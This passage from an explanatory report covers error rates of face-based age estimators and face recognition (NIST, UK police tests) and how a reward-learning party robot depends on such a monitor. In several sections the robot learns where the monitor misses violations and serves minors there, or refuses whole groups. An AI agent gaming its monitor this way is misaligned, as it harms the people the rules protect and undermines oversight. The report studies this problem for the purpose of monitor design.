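Longer sequences were also harder to learn. At 80% confidence, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four places and dropped drastically at five. If every sensor has that confidence, a sampled version of an episode keeps all the real events 51% of the time when there are three and 33% of the time when there are five, so the search has fewer correct examples of longer sequences.

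Thresholding was again sensitive to the cutoff. With all sensors at 80% confidence, a threshold of 0.7 accepted every reported event and worked well, while a threshold of 0.9 rejected every event and made learning impossible. Independent belief updating needs no threshold, but it overcounts repeated looks by treating each one as separate evidence. An agent that stays on one square can raise its estimate of having found coffee from 65% to 96% in three looks. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that it had little practical effect in their tasks. It could be larger for a camera that watches the same thirty faces all evening.

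Wrong labels still cause problems when an agent knows the right rule. When Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated noise with trained classifiers, even agents with the correct automaton fell short of their best performance. In another test, with all sensors noisy, agents that had learned their own automaton did better than agents with the correct one. With the correct automaton, small false probabilities of having finished the task added up until some episodes ended too early. They added up more slowly with the learned automaton.

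One way to avoid this problem is to write rules without yes-or-no labels. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define rules directly on a neural network's numerical representations of what the sensors observe. They report that their monitor agreed strongly with the true verdicts in robot-manipulation environments, including simulated ones. But a monitor that counts drinks per guest would still need representations that distinguish one guest from another.

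Changing the automaton can't help if two sequences of events produce the same labels but deserve different rewards. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) shows that under wrong labels there may be no reward machine that reproduces the true rewards. Suppose a rule penalizes serving Ana two drinks in one evening, and the monitor always mistakes Bea for Ana. Serving each woman one drink then produces the same labels as serving Ana two. Only the second evening deserves a penalty, but every automaton that receives only these labels has to treat the two alike.

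## How often do face-based age estimators err, and on whom?

The party monitor's error rates (*m* = 0.2, *f* = 0.1) are invented. The measured error rates of real age estimators vary with the software, the picture, the threshold, and the person's age, sex and origin.

### From a face to a verdict

An age estimator is usually a neural network trained on photographs of people whose ages are known. It takes a new photograph and returns an estimated age in years, such as 19.4. The monitor then applies a threshold. If the threshold is 18, the monitor treats everyone with an estimate of 18 or more as an adult and everyone else as a minor.

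The usual measure of accuracy is the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average gap between estimated and true age, whichever way the estimate is off. An MAE of 3 years sounds small, but a girl who has just turned 17 is only one year short of 18. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age. An MAE of 3 then implies a standard deviation of about 3.76 years, and the chance that a person of age *a* passes a threshold *T* is:

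chance of passing = 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / 3.76)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For people on their birthdays, the formula gives:

| True age | Passes a threshold of 18 | Passes a threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 17 | 40% | 1.7% |
| 19 | 60% | 6% |
| 21 | 79% | 14% |
| 25 | 97% | 50% |
| 30 | over 99% | 91% |

At a threshold of 18, the monitor would approve wine for four in ten of these 17-year-olds and refuse it to four in ten 19-year-olds. Sellers of age-restricted goods therefore often ask anyone whose estimated age is under 25 for other proof of age. Under this policy, known as Challenge 25, fewer than 2% of the 17-year-olds pass the estimate, but 94% of 19-year-olds and half of all 25-year-olds fail it. In a shop, adults who fail can show an identity card, but a robot that can't check other proof of age can only refuse them.

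### What NIST measures

The most extensive public test comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Developers submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that they have never seen. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, published the first results of the current series, for six algorithms and about eleven million photographs from four government collections:

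| Collection | Photographs | How officials took them |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | at US consular offices in Mexico |
| Border | 2.7 million | by webcam as travelers entered the US, often with the head turned or the face underexposed |
| Mugshot | 1.5 million | after arrests in the US |
| Application | 1.1 million | at US immigration offices, with good lighting, a plain background and no glasses |

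On the visa photographs, the lowest MAE had fallen from 4.3 years in NIST's 2014 test to 3.1. Five of the six algorithms beat the best one from 2014, but each gave a closer estimate than that older algorithm on at most 61% of the photographs. The ranking of the six varied with the photo collection, the error measure and the people photographed. Some developers also supplied software that directly classifies people as over an age limit or not, but it did no better than comparing an estimated age with a threshold.

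By August 2025, Hanaoka and colleagues had results for 33 algorithms. The table gives the share of people who passed a threshold of 25, by true age, for seven of them. The figures come from the application photographs and give equal weight to both sexes and to six regions of birth. The mean absolute error (MAE) is calculated for ages 18 to 24.

| Algorithm | MAE (years) | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
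|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 2.2 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Idemia 002 | 2.6 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Incode 000 | 3.0 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Neurotechnology 001 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 12.0% | 16.9% | 20.1% | 30.2% |
| Yoti 003 | 3.3 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Viante 000 | 5.0 | 9.1% | 26.0% | 37.3% | 45.2% | 69.0% |
| Hzailu 001 | 5.9 | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

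If alcohol is legal from 18, the first three age columns show missed violations, which NIST calls false positives. These errors become much more common as minors approach 18, so any algorithm looks safer in a test with many 14-year-olds than in a test with many 17-year-olds.

A 17-year-old passes only if the estimate is at least seven years too high, and MAE, being an average, is a poor guide to how often errors that large occur. Incode and Neurotechnology differ by only 0.2 years in MAE, but Neurotechnology passes more than three times as many 17-year-olds. Both pass more than the bell curve predicts for people between their 17th and 18th birthdays, which is about 2%.

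### Refusals that the threshold causes

In the last two columns, which cover adults, a low number means many false alarms. Regula's algorithm, one of the best at stopping minors, also stops 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds. Viante's stops only 31% of 20-year-olds because it overestimates young people's ages, which also leads it to let through more than a third of 17-year-olds.

Better software can't remove most of these false alarms. Hanaoka and colleagues average the false alarm rate over ages 18 to 71, weighting each year equally. Seven of those 54 years fall below the threshold of 25, so even an estimator that was never wrong would stop 13% of adults. Regula's stops 12.6%. Raising the threshold to 28 lowers Regula's miss rate among 17-year-olds from 2.4% to 0.5% but raises its false alarm rate to 19.0%. For Yoti's algorithm, the same change lowers the miss rate from 6.7% to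 1.9% and raises the false alarm rate from 9.2% to 15.2%.

The false-alarm rate of a monitor therefore depends heavily on the ages of the adults it checks. With Regula's algorithm, a threshold of 25 and minors who are all 17, *m* is about 0.02. If the adults are spread evenly between 18 and 71, *f* is about 0.13 and *J* is 0.85. If the adults are all 20, *f* rises to 0.88 and *J* drops to about 0.10.

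NIST also combines the misses for all minors into one figure, which it calls *ineffectiveness*. It says it gives older teenagers more weight because they are more likely to try to buy alcohol. It assumes that 60% of 17-year-olds would try but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds, and admits that this assumption is ad hoc. However, the published figures fit the reverse weighting, in which 14-year-olds count most. Regula's published figure is 0.3%, but the described weights would give about 1.9%. For Neurotechnology 000, an earlier version of the algorithm in the table, the published 22% would become 32%. The rates for each year of age don't have this problem.

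### Sex and region of birth

Of the 33 algorithms, 30 passed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys of those ages at a threshold of 25. The gap can be large: Yoti 003 passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. The exceptions were one algorithm from Daon and two from Neurotechnology. These groups differ somewhat in their mix of ages, but the figures for 17-year-olds alone show a similar pattern:

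| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti 003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog 001 | 13% | 14% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

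Innovatrics had one of the lowest overall error rates in the test, but its algorithm passed about 17% of girls born in East Africa and none of the boys born in Eastern Europe. Some of the groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. The 17% has a margin of error of 4 percentage points either way, and some boys born in Eastern Europe might pass even though none in the sample did.

Different algorithms do worst on different groups. Dermalog's did worst on girls from Eastern Europe. Neurotechnology's did worst on boys from Africa, and passed 84% of boys born in West Africa. A designer who knows only that "age estimation works less well for women" can't tell which guests a particular product will misjudge.

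Average errors show similar gaps. *FATE*, a slide presentation on the evaluation (Hanaoka, 2025), reports mean absolute errors ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. These figures are for application photographs of people aged 14 to 30, and errors were larger for women than for men.

Newer algorithms have narrowed some of the gaps. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 an ROC algorithm set the lowest MAE yet for people born in West Africa, at 2.9 years for women and 2.5 for men. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in the update of May 15, 2026, Innovatrics reduced its MAE for both sexes from East Africa to below 3.5 years. Dermalog had the lowest rate of wrongly accepted minors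 at a threshold of 25, 1.7% with a margin of 1 point. NIST calculates this rate for several ages, collections and weightings, so the 1.7% can't be compared directly with the 2025 figures above. It is no clearer than in 2024 which algorithm is best. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings still change with the weighting of ages, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold.

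### Too old or too young

Overestimating a minor's age removes a protection, while underestimating an adult's age denies a service. If the software tends to overestimate ages in one group, it misses more of that group's minors and raises fewer false alarms on its adults. In the bell-curve example, adding two years to every estimate raises the share of 17-year-olds who pass a threshold of 25 from 1.7% to about 6%, and lowers the share of 25-year-olds who fail from 50% to 30%.

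The high miss rates for girls born in East Africa thus point to frequent large overestimates, and adult women from the same region may be able to buy alcohol more easily than others. An algorithm that rarely passes boys from Eastern Europe may also stop young men from there more often. One 2026 result fits this reasoning for sex, though not for region. Biometric Update reports that Entrust's Onfido algorithm wrongly stopped 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men over the age limit.

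The algorithms in the 2024 test also tended to overestimate age. On the Mexican visa photographs, five of the six did so, by an average of 0.9 to 2.6 years. Neurotechnology 000 underestimated age by an average of 0.2 years, yet it passed 35% of 17-year-olds in the application photographs. An algorithm's average error across all ages can be near zero even if it overestimates young people's ages, because underestimates of older people's ages can offset those errors.

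None of these figures isolates the effect of skin tone. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It doesn't try to read skin tone from the photographs because it considers such readings unreliable, and it expects algorithms to respond to other features too, such as cheekbones, eyebrows and jaw shape. The six regions cover 34 countries in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, so the comparison leaves out people born in the Americas or Western Europe. NIST also doesn't break its results down by disability, so a guest whose condition affects facial features or growth can't look up an error rate that applies to them.

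### The picture and the person

Poorer photographs usually bring larger errors. For ages 18 to 24, Regula's MAE was 2.2 years on application photographs and 2.6 on border photographs. Yoti 003's rose from 3.3 to 4.3, and Jumio's from 3.4 to 5.6. Neurotechnology 000 did slightly better on the border photographs, though, and inbut-000 had an MAE of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 on visa photographs. NIST hasn't traced these differences to causes such as sharpness, exposure or head angle. The software nearly always returned an age, however poor the photograph was, so a monitor can't rely on it to reject photographs that are too poor to use.

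Estimates also vary between images of the same person. NIST ran the six original algorithms on 1,688 frames from a one-minute video of Patrick Grother, one of the report's authors. The estimates fluctuated even when he was nearly motionless, and more when he talked, smiled or frowned. They tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. In the border photographs, glasses increased the error of four of the six algorithms for both sexes.

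Other errors persist for years in the same person. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, holding the camera the same way each time. Six algorithms estimated his age in 1,991 of these pictures, and their estimates changed by an average of 1.6 to 2.9 years from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. All six also overestimated his age, typically by around five years and often across the whole period, and NIST doesn't know why.

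Averaging many frames would smooth out the jumps but not the five-year overestimate, so a 17-year-old guest with a face like Kalina's would still get an average estimate of 22. In one of Hanaoka's tests, the software also received an older photograph of the same person and that person's age at the time. Idemia's MAE fell from 3.0 to 2.0 years and Neurotechnology's from 5.5 to 3.6, which suggests how much of the error is specific to the individual. A party monitor could use this method only for guests it could recognize and whose older photograph and age at the time it already had.

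### From photographs to a party

NIST tests software on stored photographs and warns that this does not test a complete age check. The tests leave out live sessions, in which people can move closer or try again, as well as disguises, cosmetics and attempts to fool the camera with a picture or mask. These omissions could bias the results in either direction. A live system can prompt the user for a better picture, which should reduce errors. But nobody in the application photographs was trying to look old enough to drink, as a 16-year-old might.

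The party robot's camera would also see guests from the side, laughing, in dim light or with a glass in front of their faces. The border photographs come closest to these conditions, but even for those, an officer pointed the camera at a cooperating traveler. Separate photographs also can't show whether a monitor's errors would cluster at one table or at one time of the evening. Such clusters matter because a robot can learn where its servings go unpunished.

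Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025), which the government commissioned as it prepared to bar children under 16 from social media, tested products on people in front of live cameras, including school students. It found face-based estimates less accurate for older adults, people who weren't white, and women and girls close to the legal age limits. The last two findings broadly agree with NIST's, even though the cameras and the people were different.

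### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft withdrew age estimates from its Face API, the service that De Giacomo and colleagues had suggested for a real party. It closed the feature to new customers on June 21, 2022, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023, to stop using it. It also withdrew the features that inferred gender, emotional state, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup at the same time.

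Microsoft said that people disagree about what "emotion" means and that the link between facial expression and feeling varies between regions and groups, but these reasons apply only to inferring emotions. For sensitive attributes in general, it cited misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and "unfair denial of services". It gave no error rates for age. It acknowledged that dark or blurry images caused some errors it had first attributed to unfairness in face matching, and that poor images can be concentrated in particular demographic groups. Microsoft kept the withdrawn capabilities for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

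## How often does face recognition mistake identity, and for whom?

To enforce "exactly one drink", the party monitor has to recognize the guests it has already seen. Face recognition software converts each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person.

### Checking a claim and searching a gallery

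In *one-to-one* matching, the software compares a face with one stored photograph to check a claimed identity, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In *one-to-many* matching, the software searches a *gallery* of stored photographs for the same face, without a claimed identity. The party monitor would search a gallery of guests who have already had a drink.

The risk of a false match grows with both the number of guests and the size of the gallery. If each comparison independently has a false-match rate of *q*, a search of *N* other people's photographs has a 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ chance of returning at least one of them. When *q* is 1 in 100,000, that chance is 1% for 1,000 photographs and 63% for 100,000. Testers call this chance the search's false-positive rate, and each false positive at the party would cause a false alarm.

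Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. Each developer scores similarity on its own scale, so a threshold may be 0.8 for one product and 3,500 for another. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) points out that the scores aren't probabilities that two faces match.

### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

Most systems apply a single threshold to everyone, because they have no means of adjusting it to the person in the picture. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with the same spread in three groups, but with a different average in each. The table shows how often two different people match at a strict threshold, four standard deviations above group A's average, and at a loose one, two standard deviations above it:

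| Group | Average score | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | baseline | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 44 |
| B | half a standard deviation higher | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 15 |
| C | one standard deviation higher | 1 in 740 | 1 in 6 |

A modest shift in the average produces a large difference in false matches because the threshold is far out in the tail of the curve. The strict threshold lowers every group's rate but raises the ratio between groups A and C from 7 to 43. In the debate over face recognition, one side can therefore cite very low error rates and the other very large ratios for the same system.

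NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes unequal false-match rates to shifted scores of this kind, which can arise when developers train an algorithm on too few faces from a group. The unequal rates occur even with excellent photographs. False non-matches depend much more on the picture. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle.

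### From *Gender Shades* to NIST's 2019 report

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew wide attention to group differences with *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested how accurately commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ labeled faces as male or female. On 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, the products mislabeled between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. This task doesn't involve recognizing anyone, so the study doesn't estimate how often software mistakes one person for another, although press reports often confuse the two tasks.

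According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, *Gender Shades* prompted NIST to examine group differences in recognition itself. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The mugshots it used were labeled with each person's race. For the other photo collections, NIST used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

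Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups, and in one-to-one matching, false match rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. On the better photographs, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe, but several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false matches than men, though this difference was smaller than the one between regions. Children and old people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

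### NIST's current figures

Error rates still differ widely between groups of people in some current algorithms. The slide presentation *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026) shows how often one Innovatrics algorithm confuses two men aged 20 to 35 from the same country. The threshold is the same for everyone, with a nominal false-match rate of 1 in 33,000.

| Country of birth | False matches |
|---|---|
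| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The range is wider when sex and age also vary. A separate NIST chart for the same algorithm gives about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, somewhat worse than in the table. It gives about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women and girls aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. At these rates, a party of thirty would have about a 2% chance of at least one confusion if the guests were all young Polish men, 24% if they were young Ghanaian men, and 89% if they were Kenyan women and girls aged 20 or under.

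In one-to-many searches, the makeup of the gallery also affects the false positive rate. NIST gives an invented example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in a gallery. The algorithm confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then returns someone else about 18% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a man who isn't in it, even though the gallery has four times as many men.

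NIST's test uses good portraits of people from four regions to search a gallery of border photographs of about 350,000 adults. For one algorithm, the false-positive rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, partly because East Asian women are the largest group in the gallery. For another, no group's rate is more than three times the rate for Eastern European women. Some developers get more even rates across groups by adjusting each score based on the other scores in the gallery, so one-to-one results don't always predict how an algorithm will perform in a search.

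Group differences in false non-matches are much smaller, and algorithms have become very good at recognizing the same person. In one demonstration, Grother added his 2004 portrait to a gallery of portraits of 12 million other people. Recent algorithms ranked it first when they searched with a photograph of him with his head turned 90 degrees. But false match rates still differ between groups. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the September update changed the ranking of algorithms while the group differences persisted.

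### The face search used by UK police

UK police run about 25,000 searches a month, comparing faces from security cameras, phones and social media with about 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the results of a government-commissioned test of the software they use, a 2020 product from the German company Cognitec. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets under 18) and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups.

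In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's own photograph was in the gallery, and the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches it was absent, so any match was false. The table shows the share of searches that found the right person, followed by the share that returned a false match for each group:

| Threshold | Right person found | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
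|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

As in the bell-curve example, the ratio between groups' false match rates grows as the threshold rises. The rate for Black women is about 5 times the rate for white women at 0.70, 12 times at 0.75 and 99 times at 0.80. The last ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate. Ethnicity alone doesn't explain the pattern, since at 0.80 Black men had far fewer false matches than Asian men.

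The strictest threshold, 0.90, removed the false matches, but the software then missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers (83% for Black men). A monitor with this threshold would fail to recognize a larger share of returning Black guests than of returning white or Asian guests.

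The police haven't disclosed their threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that when a person is in the gallery, the software finds them in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower reach that figure, and the groups differ clearly at those thresholds. The police gallery is also about a hundred times as large as the test gallery, which would normally raise the number of false matches.

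Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the order a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only 7 percentage points. If the police made a similar change, many of the lost leads must have been false, or real crime images must score much lower than the volunteers' portraits. The published figures are not enough to tell how much each explanation contributes.

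The government chose an Idemia algorithm for its replacement system, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same photographs. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. At a looser threshold, where 2% of searches returned a false match, the rate was 3.8% for Black women, about 3.5 times the 1.1% rate for white women. The laboratory didn't find the differences at this threshold statistically significant. For the Cognitec software, the rate for Black women was 99 times the rate for white women at a similar overall rate.

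This is strong evidence that newer software can shrink the gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is gone. Even if all 3,914 searches were independent, finding no false matches would be compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 1 in 1,300. The searches involved only 401 people, so the uncertainty is greater. The volunteers' faces were also in focus and fully visible, and a much larger gallery would contain more people who look alike.

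### Has the gap closed?

The industry's main argument is that error rates are low in absolute terms, even where they differ between groups. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that one algorithm's false-match rate for Black women, though ten times the rate for white men, was still only 0.1%. To defend the industry, the Security Industry Association (2020) also cites a 2020 paper by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, whose title calls the best algorithms "neither racist nor sexist".

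A rate of 0.1% is low for unlocking a phone but high for searching a gallery. If a gallery holds 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the picture, and the comparisons are independent, a search at that rate returns at least one wrong person 63% of the time. At the white men's rate of 0.01%, the figure is 10%. NIST makes the same point in reply to critics who asked why such small numbers matter.

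Some claims of equal performance cover only missed matches. ID Tech, a trade publication, cites a test in which software from Paravision identified 100% of people in every racial group and of both sexes. That result doesn't include a false-match rate, and NIST finds the largest differences between groups in false matches.

Live deployments give more persuasive evidence of absolute error rates. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts from live face recognition in 2024–25, of which 10 were false. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match among more than 500,000 faces that London's rail police scanned. But eleven false matches are too few to compare ethnic groups, and operators could change the systems' thresholds and watchlists.

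The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) illustrates how much those choices matter. The laboratory ran the software on video of the same volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff, with a watchlist of 180,000 photographs:

| Threshold | Volunteers recognized | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, white women |
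|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 10.2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 92% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 0% | 0% |

The laboratory considers the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences there aren't statistically significant. But the test produced only seven false alerts at that threshold, from three people, so it could have missed even a large difference. At 50, the differences are significant. With a more typical watchlist of 18,000 photographs, the laboratory expects a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women who pass the camera, more than the limit of 1 in 1,000 that police guidance suggests. With 1,800 photographs, the expected rate is within the limit, and the laboratory judges the same threshold equitable.

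Critics also object that test photographs are better than pictures from the field. NIST agrees, but says that good photographs are enough to produce unequal false matches, and that poor ones may widen or narrow the gap, depending on the algorithm. Grother shows that shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels can give two different people a high similarity score, and that both kinds of error increase as the head turns away from the camera. In the Corsight test, the recognition rate ranged from 84% to 93% across filming days, a slightly wider range than across ethnic groups within either sex.

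As vendors say, the best current algorithms make very few mistakes at strict thresholds, and some treat groups much more evenly than older ones did. Face recognition in use may not perform as well, because users can keep older software or loosen the threshold. Police kept five-year-old software in service after learning that its errors were unequal across groups, and they went back to a looser threshold because the stricter one produced fewer leads. A party host who wanted to catch every guest taking a second drink would have a similar reason to lower the threshold, and false matches would then rise first among the guests whose faces the software distinguishes least well.

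### Children and teenagers

A monitor that protects minors must also recognize them, but there is less evidence on how often face recognition misidentifies them. NIST's one-to-many comparison of demographic groups includes only adults. Its one-to-one charts and the UK tests put everyone from 12 to 20 in one group, which hides any difference in error rates between 12-year-olds and 20-year-olds.

How often young people are falsely matched depends on the software. With Cognitec at a threshold of 0.80, 3.3% of searches for people aged 12 to 20 returned a false match, compared with 0.1% for people aged 42 or over. With Corsight at a threshold of 45, the rate was 0.3% for the youngest group and 3.2% for people in their twenties. Apple says the chance that a random stranger can unlock someone's phone with Face ID is less than 1 in a million. It warns that the chance is higher for children under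 13, whose features may not have fully developed, and for twins and siblings who look alike.

Children's faces also change as they grow, which makes them harder to recognize from old photographs. Grother reports that when a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI had to recognize people from pictures taken ten years earlier, it missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored picture dated from their early teens. Some other algorithms did much better, and recognition was generally most accurate for people between 30 and 60.

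Aging hardly affects a monitor that takes its own pictures and keeps them for one evening, though it matters if the host supplies a guest list with old school photographs. Relatives who look alike are a greater concern over a single evening. The UK volunteers included one pair of identical twins, and when Cognitec's and Idemia's software compared photographs of the two, both programs gave scores typical of a single person. Neither program mistook one twin for the other in the test, but at a party, only the first twin to get a drink would be in the gallery when the monitor searched for the second, so the search could easily return the first.

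## How do unequal error rates become unequal treatment?

Age estimators and face recognition software err more often on some groups of people than on others. If a monitor only wrote reports, a gap of 20 percentage points in false alarms between two groups would stay at 20 points. An agent that learns from the monitor can turn it into a gap of 100 points in how often it serves each group, because it compares the penalties for serving a group with a fixed reward and then serves either everyone in the group or no one.

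### Two tables

Suppose the party robot can tell two tables apart but can't sense anyone's age. The guests keep swapping chairs within each table, so the robot can learn only the average result of delivering to each table. One guest in ten at each table is a minor. The monitor misses 5% of violations at both tables. It falsely flags 5% of servings to adults at table A and 25% at table B, where most guests belong to a group whose ages the software tends to underestimate.

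The robot gains an average of *g* − *k* × (flag rate) per delivery, so it serves a table only if the flag rate there is below *g* / *k*. With *g* = 1 and *k* = 5, the cutoff is 0.20:

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for adults, per 100 deliveries | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Flags for minors, per 100 deliveries | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Flag rate | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Average gain per delivery | +0.30 | −0.60 |
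| What the robot learns | serve everyone | serve no one |

The robot serves no adults at table B, although the monitor would have classified three quarters of them correctly. At table A, it serves minors as well as adults because it can't tell them apart and the reward for serving the adults is larger than the penalties.

The robot treats the two tables differently only when the penalty is between about 3.1 and 7.1 times the task reward. With a smaller penalty it serves both, and with a larger one it serves neither. A cutoff can also lead to equal treatment despite unequal error rates. If the monitor falsely flagged 10% of adults at table B, the flag rate there would be 0.185, and the robot would serve B as fully as A.

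### Budgets and shields

Suppose the robot instead has a budget of two expected flags per evening, and each table seats ten guests. The robot can deliver more drinks per flag at table A, so it serves all ten guests there first, which uses 1.4 flags. The remaining 0.6 is enough for about 1.9 deliveries to table B, or 19% of its guests. If the robot served both tables equally, it could serve 43% of each, but it would deliver 8.7 drinks in total instead of 11.9. A budget therefore reduces the exclusion, but the robot still serves table B only with the flags left over from table A.

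A shield blocks the deliveries that the monitor would have flagged. If the robot isn't penalized for blocked attempts, it tries to serve everyone, and the shield lets through 95% of the adults' drinks at table A and 75% at table B. The gap in service is 20 percentage points, the same as the gap in false alarms.

The larger gap returns if the robot loses enough from each blocked attempt. When each one carries a loss of *c*, the robot's average gain at a table is *g* − (*g* + *c*) × (flag rate), the same as under a penalty of *g* + *c*. With *g* = 1, it stops serving table B once *c* exceeds about 2.1. Limited time can have the same effect even when *c* is zero. Ten trips to table A deliver 8.6 drinks on average and ten trips to table B deliver 6.8, so a robot with time for only ten trips makes them all to table A if enough guests there are thirsty.

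### Unequal misses

Unequal miss rates do the opposite kind of harm when the penalty is mild and the robot can learn where the minors sit. Suppose the penalty *k* is 1.25, and the monitor misses 5% of servings to minors at one table and 25% at another. Serving a minor then brings an average penalty of 1.19 at the first table and 0.94 at the second, against a reward of 1 at either. The robot therefore refuses every minor at the first table and serves every minor at the second, so a 20-point gap in error rates again becomes a 100-point gap in treatment.

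A designer who knew only the average miss rate could easily choose such a penalty. With equal numbers of minors at the two tables, the average is 15%, so any penalty above 1.18 would seem to be enough, but protecting the minors at the second table takes a penalty above 1.33. In a real deployment, those minors might be girls born in East Africa, whom several age estimators pass as adults more often than they pass other minors.

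### What the records leave out

Once the robot stops serving table B, the monitor has nothing to flag there. If the robot used to serve both tables equally, the overall flag rate falls from 23% to 14%, and the false-alarm rate among the adults it serves from 15% to 5%. The monitor looks more accurate and the robot more obedient, although the monitor hasn't changed and half the guests get no alcohol.

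Statisticians call this *selective labels*, a problem in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. For example, a bank sees repayment or default only among the people it lends to. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017, and points to an older counterpart in medicine. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect have a disease, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be biased.

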